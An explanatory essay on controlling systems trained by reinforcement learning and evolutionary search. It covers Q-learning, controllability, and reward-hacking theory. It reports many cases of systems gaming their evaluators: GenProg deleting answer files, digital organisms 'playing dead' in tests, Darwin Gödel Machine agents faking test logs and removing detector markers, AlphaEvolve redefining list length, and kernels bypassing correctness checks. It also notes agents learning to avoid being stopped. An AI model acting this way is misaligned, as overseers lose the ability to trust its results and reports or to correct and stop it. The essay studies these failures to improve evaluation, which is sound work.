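# Controlling systems that learn by trial and error: unexpected behaviour, methods of control and autonomous weapons

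## What trial-and-error learning is and what it means to control it

Trial-and-error learning is a way of getting a computer to perform a task without programming the steps. A program tries out some behaviour, a scoring rule gives that behaviour a number, and the program changes so that high-scoring behaviour turns up more often in later tries. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. Two families of methods, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, work this way. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a system that observes a situation and chooses actions) becomes more likely to take the actions that led to high scores. In evolutionary search, the computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes and drops the worse ones. Engineers have used these methods to make game players, robot controllers, spacecraft antennas and coding assistants.

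Trial-and-error learning is attractive because the designer does not have to specify how to do the task, only how to recognise that it has gone well. This also makes the trained agents hard to control. A programmer who writes out every step can usually explain afterwards why the program did what it did, whereas a designer who trains an agent has only a scoring rule and the finished agent, and has to work out why it behaves as it does.

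### Reinforcement learning

At each step the agent is in some state s, which is the situation as far as the agent can observe it. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy.

Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

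G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives at once counts as 10, and the same reward three steps later counts as 7.29. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. A γ close to 1 gives later rewards more weight, so the agent may accept a loss now for a gain later.

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods for raising the return. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s,a), for every pair of state and action. The entry is an estimate of the return the agent will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step the method corrects one entry:

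Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The reward received plus the discounted highest entry for the new state gives a new estimate, and the bracket is this new estimate minus the old one. The step size α sets what fraction of that difference the update adds to the old estimate.

Suppose a robot collects empty cans in an office. It gets +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The battery is low, and the table holds 2.0 for searching, 1.5 for waiting and 3.0 for recharging. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 0.9. The robot tries searching, finds a can, and the battery is still low. The best entry for "low" is 3.0, so the update is

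Q(low, search) ← 2.0 + 0.1 × [1 + 0.9 × 3.0 − 2.0] = 2.17.

Searching now looks slightly better than before. On the next try the battery runs out. The reward is −3, the rescuer charges the robot fully, and the best entry for a full battery is perhaps 4.0. The bracket comes to −3 + 3.6 − 2.17 = −1.57, and the entry drops back to about 2.01. Over thousands of such steps the entries settle, and the robot learns either to recharge or to gamble on one more can, depending on how often the gamble succeeds, without anyone having written a rule about when to recharge.

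For this to work, the robot must sometimes take an action that does not have the highest entry, which researchers call exploration. Otherwise it might never retry an action that went badly once by chance. If the robot keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table provably converges to the correct values. Most interesting tasks have far too many states for a table (backgammon has about 10²⁰), so a neural network replaces it and estimates the values of unvisited states from similar states the agent has visited. The convergence proof for the table does not apply to the network. Other methods adjust the policy directly, without a value table, but the reward plays the same part in them.

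### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search needs a way to represent candidate solutions as data and a function that assigns each candidate a number, called its fitness. It doesn't need states or step-by-step rewards. The textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* describes the process. The algorithm first creates a population of random candidates and scores them. It then selects parents, with better odds for the fitter candidates, recombines pairs of them, and randomly mutates the offspring. It scores the offspring and selects which individuals go on to the next generation. This cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out. Weak candidates usually keep a small chance of becoming parents, because a search that favours the fittest too strongly can get stuck on a mediocre solution whose near neighbours are all worse.

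A standard toy problem is OneMax, in which the goal is a string made only of ones. *Clever Algorithms* describes a scoring function that gives the number of correct bits but not their positions. A population of four six-bit strings might be 110100 (fitness 3), 101011 (fitness 4), 010000 (fitness 1) and 001000 (fitness 1). The two fittest become parents. Cutting both after the third bit and swapping the ends gives the children 110011 and 101100. Mutation then flips one random bit in each child, which in this example raises one child's fitness and lowers the other's. The four fittest of the six strings survive.

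| String | Where it came from | Fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111011 | child, third bit flipped | 5 | survives |
| 101011 | parent | 4 | survives |
| 110100 | parent | 3 | survives |
| 001100 | child, first bit flipped | 2 | survives |
| 010000 | first population | 1 | dropped |
| 001000 | first population | 1 | dropped |

Average fitness rose from 2.25 to 3.5 in one generation. No individual string learned anything, because each stays the same for as long as it exists and only the population changes. In Q-learning, by contrast, the agent learns from every step it takes. An evolutionary method that breeds game players typically scores each player only by how many games it won, so a bad move in a winning game gets as much credit as the move that won it.

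### Why the designer has to examine the result

In real use, these methods are meant to find answers nobody has, unlike in OneMax, where the designer knows the answer beforehand. Neither method contains a description of how to reach the answer. The Q-learning update has a term for the reward but none for how it was earned, and selection compares only fitness values. Eiben and Smith, in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*, count this as a strength because evolutionary algorithms are "blind to human preconceptions" and often find effective solutions that a human designer would not think of.

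*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross based on a meeting with robotics and AI experts, considers the same property in terms of safety. It compares reinforcement learning to a drop of water landing on top of an unknown mountain. An observer can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, but not its route or when it will arrive. The report calls the way a trained system will perform its task "entirely unpredictable", which is stronger than the comparison supports, because the drop's destination is predictable. Similarly, if training works, the designer can count on a high score. But a system can get a high score in many ways, and the designer may have had only one of them in mind.

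The designer therefore has to check what the system has learned. This is easy for a table with five entries, where the designer can read what the robot will do when its battery is low. It is much harder for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on the joint effect of millions or billions of numbers, so the designer has to rely on testing, which means running the system in a sample of situations and watching what it does. The ICRC report states that nobody can try every input, or even know what fraction of the possible outputs the tests have covered, so any figure for reliability is an estimate. Simulation adds more test cases, but simulators have errors of their own, and an agent that does well in a simulator may do badly in the real world.

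This kind of examination can reveal two faults, both defined in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). Reward hacking, which also has a mathematical definition, is gaining high reward by exploiting a mismatch between the reward as written and what the designer wanted. Goal misgeneralisation is competently pursuing the wrong goal in new conditions, even though the reward during training was right. Designers can fix reward hacking by improving the reward function, but to fix goal misgeneralisation they have to change the range of situations the agent meets in training instead.

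### Frozen policies and learning in use

All this testing assumes that the policy tested is the one put into service. This is true of a frozen policy, which no longer changes because training has stopped, so whatever the tests found remains true of it. A frozen policy can still surprise people, because it may meet situations the tests left out, and many policies choose partly at random. The ICRC report found in 2019 that most civilian applications kept training and use separate, since combining them led to more errors. Ngo and colleagues also assume separate phases for most of their analysis, for simplicity.

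When a system keeps learning after deployment, its policy changes, so a test result may describe a version that no longer exists. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification", rather than computing time, as the main drawback of continued learning. A released language model's benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and, sometimes, approval from an outside body all refer to one exact set of stored numbers. If those numbers change, the documents no longer describe the model in use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) names two ways in which a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour: malicious users could feed it poisoned data, or new learning could accidentally overwrite its safety training.

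Trying out actions can also be dangerous in itself. In a common teaching example, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff to reach a goal, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. Q-learning finds the shortest path, which runs right along the edge. But while the agent is still exploring, one action in ten is random, and some of these take it over the cliff. The values in its table are correct for an agent that always takes the best action, which this one does not yet do. Such falls are harmless in a simulator, but an agent that learns while in use makes its mistakes in the real world.

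One reason to train a system in deployment is that simulators are inaccurate. Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, trains its coding agent Composer on real user interactions because any simulation of users introduces modelling error. Cursor described its method in March 2026. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company serves model versions directly to users, turns their reactions into reward and can ship an improved version every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The same summary reports reward hacking in production, where the model learned to avoid negative rewards by emitting broken tool calls and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Strictly speaking, this is a series of frozen policies, each used for a few hours, and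 testing has to keep up with that pace. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a similar service that updates an agent's weights, the numbers inside its neural network, from work done in deployment. It has to learn from one attempt at each task, because a real situation cannot be replayed to see what another action would have done.

A system can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan (2026) left the language model unchanged and gave it an external memory, where the system wrote short rules drawn from each success, failure or correction. Success rates rose, and they also rose when one model read a memory built by another, so the learning was in the stored rules. A test of the model alone would have missed this change in the whole system's policy. Such learning is at least easy to undo, because an operator can correct or delete an item in memory without retraining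 the model, as *RADE* (2026) points out.

### Four parts of control

Controllability is the extent to which people can predict, limit, correct and stop a system. A technical specification for automated AI systems from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024) uses the word in a similar way. It covers how to observe a system's state, how to transfer control to another party, what resources the transfer takes, and how to verify all this. People may have some of the four abilities without the others. For example, a robot lawnmower that wanders at random is hard to predict in detail, but a boundary wire limits it and a button stops it.

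**Predicting** what a system will do relies mostly on testing. The ICRC report distinguishes predictability, which is knowing what a system will do in a given circumstance, from reliability, which is how seldom it fails. It also distinguishes knowing the process from knowing the outcome. Anyone can understand how a fire sprinkler that opens at 68 °C works, but nobody can say in advance which day it will go off or what it will soak. Every system that reacts to its surroundings has this uncertainty about outcomes, and a learned policy adds uncertainty about the process.

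The main advantage of **limiting** a system is that it doesn't require understanding the policy. The designer can remove some of the system's options, so that the can-collecting robot, for example, cannot choose to recharge when its battery is full. The operator can restrict the system's task, location and running time so that it meets fewer unfamiliar situations. Engineers can also add a separate, simpler system that overrides the policy before it breaks a safety limit, which is called run-time assurance. But limits protect only against dangers that someone has thought of, and tight limits may also rule out the unexpected good solutions that trial and error was meant to find.

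**Correcting** usually means changing the reward or the training environment and training again. If the robot risks draining its battery too often, the designer can raise the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 10, or train it in a building where cans are scarce. The designer changes the conditions for learning rather than editing the behaviour directly as a line of code. The new policy also needs testing, because training a neural network on new material can damage what it could do before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

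**Stopping** a system can be left to a human supervisor, who needs an up-to-date picture of what is happening, enough time, and a working link or physical control, according to the ICRC report. Any of these can be missing, and supervisors tend to trust a machine too much when it is nearly always right. An automatic fail-safe can act when the supervisor is too slow, but halting is not always safe, since an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and a car that brakes hard on a busy motorway may cause a crash. In reinforcement learning, if a stop cuts off the robot's rewards and the update includes that loss, the actions that led to the stop lose value in the table. The robot can then learn to avoid being stopped, unless its designer has built in interruptibility.

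## Evolved circuits, simulated creatures and programs

### A circuit its designer could only partly explain

A learned system can be hard to predict even when it is small enough to draw on one page. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used evolutionary search to configure a real field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections can be set by software. The resulting circuit worked, but he could only partly explain how. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes its task, which was to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

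An engineer would normally time the tones with a clock, or with a capacitor that takes a known time to charge through a resistor, but Thompson allowed neither. The circuit could use only 100 cells, in a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. A signal crosses each cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas the slower tone repeats once a millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The 1,800 bits that configure this corner served as the genome, and the search began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each string onto the chip and fed the resulting circuit ten half-second bursts of tone, five at each frequency, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

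fitness = | k₁ × (sum over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum over the 10 kHz bursts) |

The vertical bars remove the sign of the difference, so either tone could be the one that gives 5 volts. The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but they prevented the scoring from rewarding useless circuits that just pass their input to their output. Such circuits should score zero, but with both constants set to 1, small measurement effects gave them a positive score and the search got stuck on them.

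The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input. Around generation 2,550 the output had waveforms that Thompson calls "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

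He then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He eliminated about half the cells and wires by tracing every path that led to the output. Next, a program held cells at a constant value, one at a time, and released a cell if performance suffered. This left a working part of 32 cells. But some cells with no path to the output could not be held constant without harming the circuit. Holding one such cell's function constant degraded the circuit severely, although the function's result was not sent anywhere.

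This was possible because a wiring diagram leaves out most of the physics. A logic gate is a group of transistors with high gain. Designers keep the transistors fully on or fully off so that 0 and 1 describe them adequately, but Thompson's fitness function did not require this, and the evolved circuit used the gates as analogue components. Neighbouring cells also share power wiring and affect each other electromagnetically. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells could have influenced the circuit in either of these ways, but did not establish which.

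The circuit was sensitive to temperature for a related reason. Without a clock, its only measure of time was the delay of its components, which changes with temperature. During the search, the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to flicker. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip cooled to 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone flickered instead.

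Later accounts often describe the circuit as more fragile than this. Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and exploited peculiarities of one particular chip. Thompson did expect trouble on another chip, but the test he reports used a different region of the same chip. There the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, while another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. A further 100 generations restored perfect performance. As a remedy, he proposed scoring every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures. This would widen the range of conditions during the search without changing the goal. Designers try to prevent goal misgeneralisation in the same way.

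Paul Layzell met a stranger case of the same kind when he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own. He worked with ten transistors on a board of programmable switches, without capacitors, and wanted a frequency of 25 kHz. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give the fitness function. For any output above 60 Hz it was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

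Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. The fraction f_min / f_max equals 1 when the frequency is constant, and the last bracket is largest when f equals the target. Layzell had added the term a because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the search could not make progress without rewarding a strong output.

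Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. The term a also rewarded an amplifier whose output was noise, and these circuits had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as the aerial. The signals held steady for the 2 milliseconds of the measurement, so the circuits also earned credit for frequency. Bird and Layzell also report oscillators that stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and circuits from earlier experiments that worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because it had become part of the circuit.

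### Faulty scores, faulty simulators and good solutions

Most evolutionary search runs in software, where physical effects such as radio waves play no part, but it produces similar surprises. Lehman and his fellow editors asked researchers for first-hand accounts of them and published 32 of the 90 submissions. Most of the surprises came from a score that measured the wrong thing, a bug in the simulator, or a good solution that nobody had expected.

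Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that stood still. He changed the score to the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that had started lowest, which a tower could not raise by standing still. The scores then improved nearly tenfold, but when Krcah watched the creatures, he saw a long pole with a heavy head that scored well without jumping. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

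The same fault occurs in program repair. GenProg evolves changes to a faulty program and scores each version by how many tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The winning version returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave every candidate full marks. When the experimenters limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used none. The people who wrote these tests had human programmers in mind, who would not repair a sorting program by making it return an empty list.

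The most important case for testing comes from Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to keep their copying rate from rising so that he could study another effect. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment.

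Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead", though an organism need not know that it is in a test. Mutations produced many kinds of fast organisms, and the filter removed all except those whose speed depended on the input. Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. Organisms then evolved that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time, and one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

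Evolutionary searches also exploit bugs in simulators. Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and expected to need many generations. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found nothing wrong with the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The evolved controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store, and the number overflowed to zero. The simulator therefore registered no strain on the pilot or the aircraft and gave a perfect score. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with few cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, sank slightly into the ground between steps, and drifted along on the force with which the simulator pushed them out. The researchers raised the minimum size, adjusted the time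 step and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

A suspicious result can also be right. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to recover from damage, so they first evolved many different gaits in simulation. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into boxes and keeps the best one in each. Each box held gaits with a particular combination of percentages for how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the box for 0% on all six feet would stay empty. When the algorithm filled it, they watched the video and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

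This resembles Krcah's falling pole, because both creatures met the literal terms of a measurement in a way nobody had expected. But Krcah wanted jumping and didn't get it, whereas Cully's team wanted many ways to move without relying on particular feet, and this was one. The search algorithm has no information about what the researchers wanted, so a person has to check the result. Babak Hodjat had to do so when a search returned a set of logic rules that seemed too short to do its job. He expected a scoring bug, but when he tested the rules on every possible case, they always gave the right answer. They could be that short because they relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated them.

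### Gaak, the robot that left its exhibition

People often mention a robot called Gaak alongside these cases. In 2002 the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, ran a show in which wheeled "predator" robots hunted "prey" robots for energy. According to *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002), Professor Noel Sharkey, who led the project, left Gaak in a makeshift paddock outside the arena and turned away for 15 minutes. When he came back, it had forced its way out, gone down an access slope and left through the centre's front door. A visitor nearly ran it over at the entrance to the car park. *Robot on the run*, another version of the news report, adds that Gaak was out of the arena for minor repairs.

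Gaak probably did not learn to escape that afternoon, although Sharkey told reporters that the robots had learnt a significant amount since March and that the escape had surprised everyone. The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it*, a report on the launch, describes an evolutionary method in which staff periodically took the two robots with the most energy and programmed half of the "genes" of each into another robot, which replaced the weakest. If that account is right, a robot's rules stayed the same between breeding rounds, so it could not have learnt anything from 15 minutes in a paddock.

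Breeding could still have given Gaak habits that helped it escape, such as following an edge or pushing on when something blocked its way. Those habits would have earned it energy in the arena, where leaving the building had never been rewarded. A robot that keeps moving and steers around obstacles will eventually get out of a flimsy paddock, and a slope and an open door could then take it outside. A test to tell evolved skill from wandering would have put Gaak and an unevolved robot in the same paddock many times and compared how often each got out. The reports describe one escape and no such comparison.

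The story has also grown in the retelling. A 2016 post on a University of Oxford politics blog describes Gaak following a barrier, finding a gap and crossing the car park to the M1 motorway, and concludes that learning machines are unpredictable. Higgens's report doesn't mention a motorway. Wandering alone would explain the events it describes, and the clearest failures were a weak fence and leaving Gaak unsupervised for 15 minutes.

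### Evolution with a language model

In Thompson's search, mutations flipped bits at random. Researchers have since replaced random mutation with a language model, which reads a program that has scored well and proposes a changed version. Scoring and selection work as before. The best-known such system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), its applications include data-centre scheduling, circuit simplification, the training of language models and matrix multiplication. A program can grade all of these tasks.

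The user divides the work into a block of code that may change and a fixed part, called the harness, that does the scoring. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), for example, the block proposes the centres of circles, and the harness rejects malformed answers, computes a radius r and returns it as the score. The block can contain anything from a fixed pattern to its own randomised search. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes the loop of editing and scoring in reinforcement learning terms, with the program as the state, an edit as the action and the harness's score as the reward.

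A language model can write whole functions in one step, so it can exploit a flaw that random changes would hardly ever reach. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacking a frequent failure in its experiments. One user found that the system had defined a new type of list and redefined its length, so that any check measuring such a list gets whatever number the program supplies. AlphaEvolve's developers had written down common patterns of reward hacking, and a second language model used them to criticise a user's set-up before the search began. This removed some loopholes, but reward hacks still commonly appeared during the search.

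*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports another weakness, which arises when an evaluator tests a condition only at sample points. Suppose a function must not fall below zero anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it equals zero at all eleven points, yet it is negative everywhere else. A finer grid makes such functions harder to find, but excluding them takes a proof that covers the gaps between the points. In the same study, AlphaEvolve also exploited cheap language models that served as unreliable judges.

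In February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. It evolved kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics chips, and the company reported that many ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers ran the kernels and found that one of the most impressive was slower than the original. Sakana AI then acknowledged that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check through a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. The company tightened the evaluation and revised its claims.

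The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia published later in 2025, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. Some agents wrote text that looked like the log of a test they had never run. The researchers then scored agents with a detector that looked for special markers in the logs, and one agent got full marks by removing the code that wrote the markers. The researchers could trace this because the system stores every version and its ancestors, but a detector that depends on logs written by the agent's own code can still be fooled in the same way.

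*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two failures that arose from small gaps in the evaluation. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already read, and an eviction policy decides which of them to delete when memory is short. Each evolved policy returned a list of entries to keep, but the evaluator never checked that the list's length matched the memory budget. The search also found a change that effectively did nothing and still scored well. The researchers added a length check, corrected the evolved programs and ran the full test again.

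In a later run the winning program had changed code that was supposed to be locked. Markers in the file showed which part could evolve, but the language model received a standard prompt to "suggest improvements to the program" that did not mention them. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one from the same run, admitting that a single run could not rule out luck. A clearer prompt would probably help, but it would be safer for the evaluator to load the locked code from its own copy, so that a candidate's changes to that code would have no effect.

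An evaluator that is itself a neural network is harder to repair. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a newer collection of anecdotes, includes one from Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project that evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers. The project used MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind the elbow-walking robot, and another model scored the answers. Some prompts caused the scoring model to label safe answers as unsafe, and the search then favoured those prompts. The team replaced the score with a judge that compares answers with each other, which was harder to exploit.

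A single cheating program can quickly take over a population. Suppose 49 honest programs score 1 each, a cheating program scores 50, and the search picks parents in proportion to their scores. The cheat is then picked about half the time (50/99). If half of the next generation inherits the trick, about 98% of the parents picked from that generation will be cheats. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper that tries to prevent this. After a candidate passes its evaluation, a separate agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Candidates that fail this inspection cannot become parents. But the inspecting agent is also an evaluator, and experience with Rainbow Teaming suggests that a search could come to favour programs that get past it.

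It is unclear how much evolution contributes to these systems. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent sampling, in which the model writes many fresh solutions instead of building on earlier ones, can often match evolutionary search while processing a fraction of the text. This would save a good deal of energy, since an evolutionary run can take tens of thousands of calls to a model. Cheating would remain a problem, because keeping the highest-scoring of many samples also selects for solutions that exploit flaws in the score.

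### How much the anecdotes prove

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common and not a rare exception. The number of stories they collected makes this plausible, but they published what they call a "greatest hits" selection, and nobody counted the searches that went as planned, so the rate is unknown. They suggest a survey of researchers as future work. The work on AlphaEvolve is somewhat better evidence, since its users were not collecting oddities when they ran into reward hacks, but these are described only as "frequent", without a rate.

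For someone who has to rely on the result, however, the share of candidates that cheat is a misleading figure, because the search returns its highest scorer. Thompson's run evaluated about 250,000 circuits (50 in each of 5,000 generations). If one candidate in 100,000 exploited a flaw, and candidates were independent, the chance of at least one such candidate in a run of that size would be

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^250,000 ≈ 0.92

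Evolved candidates descend from one another, so the true figure would differ. But a flaw that testers would almost never find by trying candidates at random can still determine which candidate wins, if exploiting it scores higher than doing the task as intended.

Another objection is that each case is just a faulty specification, since the computer did what the score rewarded and a better score would have prevented it. This is true of GenProg's empty list, which one more test fixes. It fits Thompson's circuit less well. His score rewarded separating two tones, and the circuit did that, but he had not specified every temperature and every piece of silicon on which it should keep working. If that also counts as a faulty specification, the term covers everything a designer might care about, and the objection is true by definition.

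Even when the score is clearly wrong, the mistake is easier to see afterwards. Krcah's correction opened a new loophole, and Ofria needed several attempts although he knew exactly what he wanted to prevent. In the AlphaEvolve project on ranking functions, the most time-consuming part was revising the set-up until the score matched the mathematical goal. William Punch used evolutionary search to help physicists look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with the physicists' own well-tested energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model and ran the search again, but the result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

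## The boat-racing agent that never finished the race

Reinforcement learning agents exploit faulty scores much as evolved programs do. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained to play it. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, although most people understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that a high score would reflect a good race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

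The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed so that it hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course.

The post doesn't say how many agents OpenAI trained or how many of them found the lagoon, so the case shows that this can happen but not how often. Circling was the better way to play by the score the agent was trained on, so its behaviour can't be explained by a lack of skill, and more training would not have sent it back to the course.

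### Why circling can be worth more than finishing

A simplified model shows how a finishing bonus can fail to solve the problem. Suppose that a lap of the lagoon takes four steps and pays 12 points at the end, and that the boat can go on circling for ever. The finish line is 20 steps away. Crossing it pays 100 points and ends the episode, so no more points follow. With a discount rate γ of 0.99, the two returns are

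circling = 12 × (γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + …) = 12γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁴) ≈ 293

finishing = 100 × γ²⁰ ≈ 82

The agent therefore circles. To make it finish instead, the designer would need a finishing bonus B with B × 0.99²⁰ > 293, or more than about 358 points. Circling for a while and then finishing is no better than the best of the two pure plans, always circling or heading straight for the finish, because the boat faces the same choice after every lap.

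Making the agent more short-sighted doesn't help either. A lower γ reduces the value of the endless laps, but it also reduces the value of a finish line 20 steps away. The bonus has to exceed 12 / (γ¹⁶(1 − γ⁴)), which is at least about 146 for any γ. With γ = 0.999 it is about 3,050, so an agent that gives more weight to distant rewards needs a much larger bonus.

With a time limit of 60 steps and no discounting, the boat would finish the race, but only at the last possible moment, because 15 laps earn 180 points while ten laps followed by a dash to the finish earn 220. Rewarding each target only once works better. At γ = 0.99, the boat would make a single lap and then finish the race. But a designer would probably think of this rule only after seeing the boat go round in circles.

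Enough laps at 12 points each earn more than a bonus of 100, but this is easy to miss without adding them up. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, attribute many cases of reward hacking to people misjudging how small rewards accumulate in this way. Many others arise because people fail to predict which actions will earn the most, as when an agent exploits a bug.

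### When a reward can be hacked

The score in CoastRunners was a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true reward, which is what the designer actually wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when a proxy is open to exploitation. Write J₁(π) for the return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its return under the true reward. The pair of reward functions is hackable if the agent has two policies π and π′ available such that

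J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The proxy and true reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, as switching from racing to circling does. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. If the robot picks a set of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. It sometimes gives two plans the same reward when the owner would prefer one, but it never gives a worse plan a higher reward than a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms.

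The first proxy stops being safe if the robot may also act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy return of 0 and a true return (its worth to the owner) of 1. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

A stochastic policy may choose its actions with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training, or both rank all policies in the same order.

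The reason is easiest to see if the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Suppose that a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and that neither is useless. Then some policy must be best under both rewards, and some policy must be worst under both. We can rescale the returns so that the best policy gets 10 and the worst gets 0 without changing the rankings. Suppose a third policy gets 4 from the proxy and 6 from the true reward. A fair coin toss between the best and worst policies gets 5 from each. Switching from the third policy to the coin toss raises the proxy return from 4 to 5 but lowers the true return from 6 to 5, so the pair is hackable after all. The pair can be unhackable only if every policy has the same rescaled return under both rewards.

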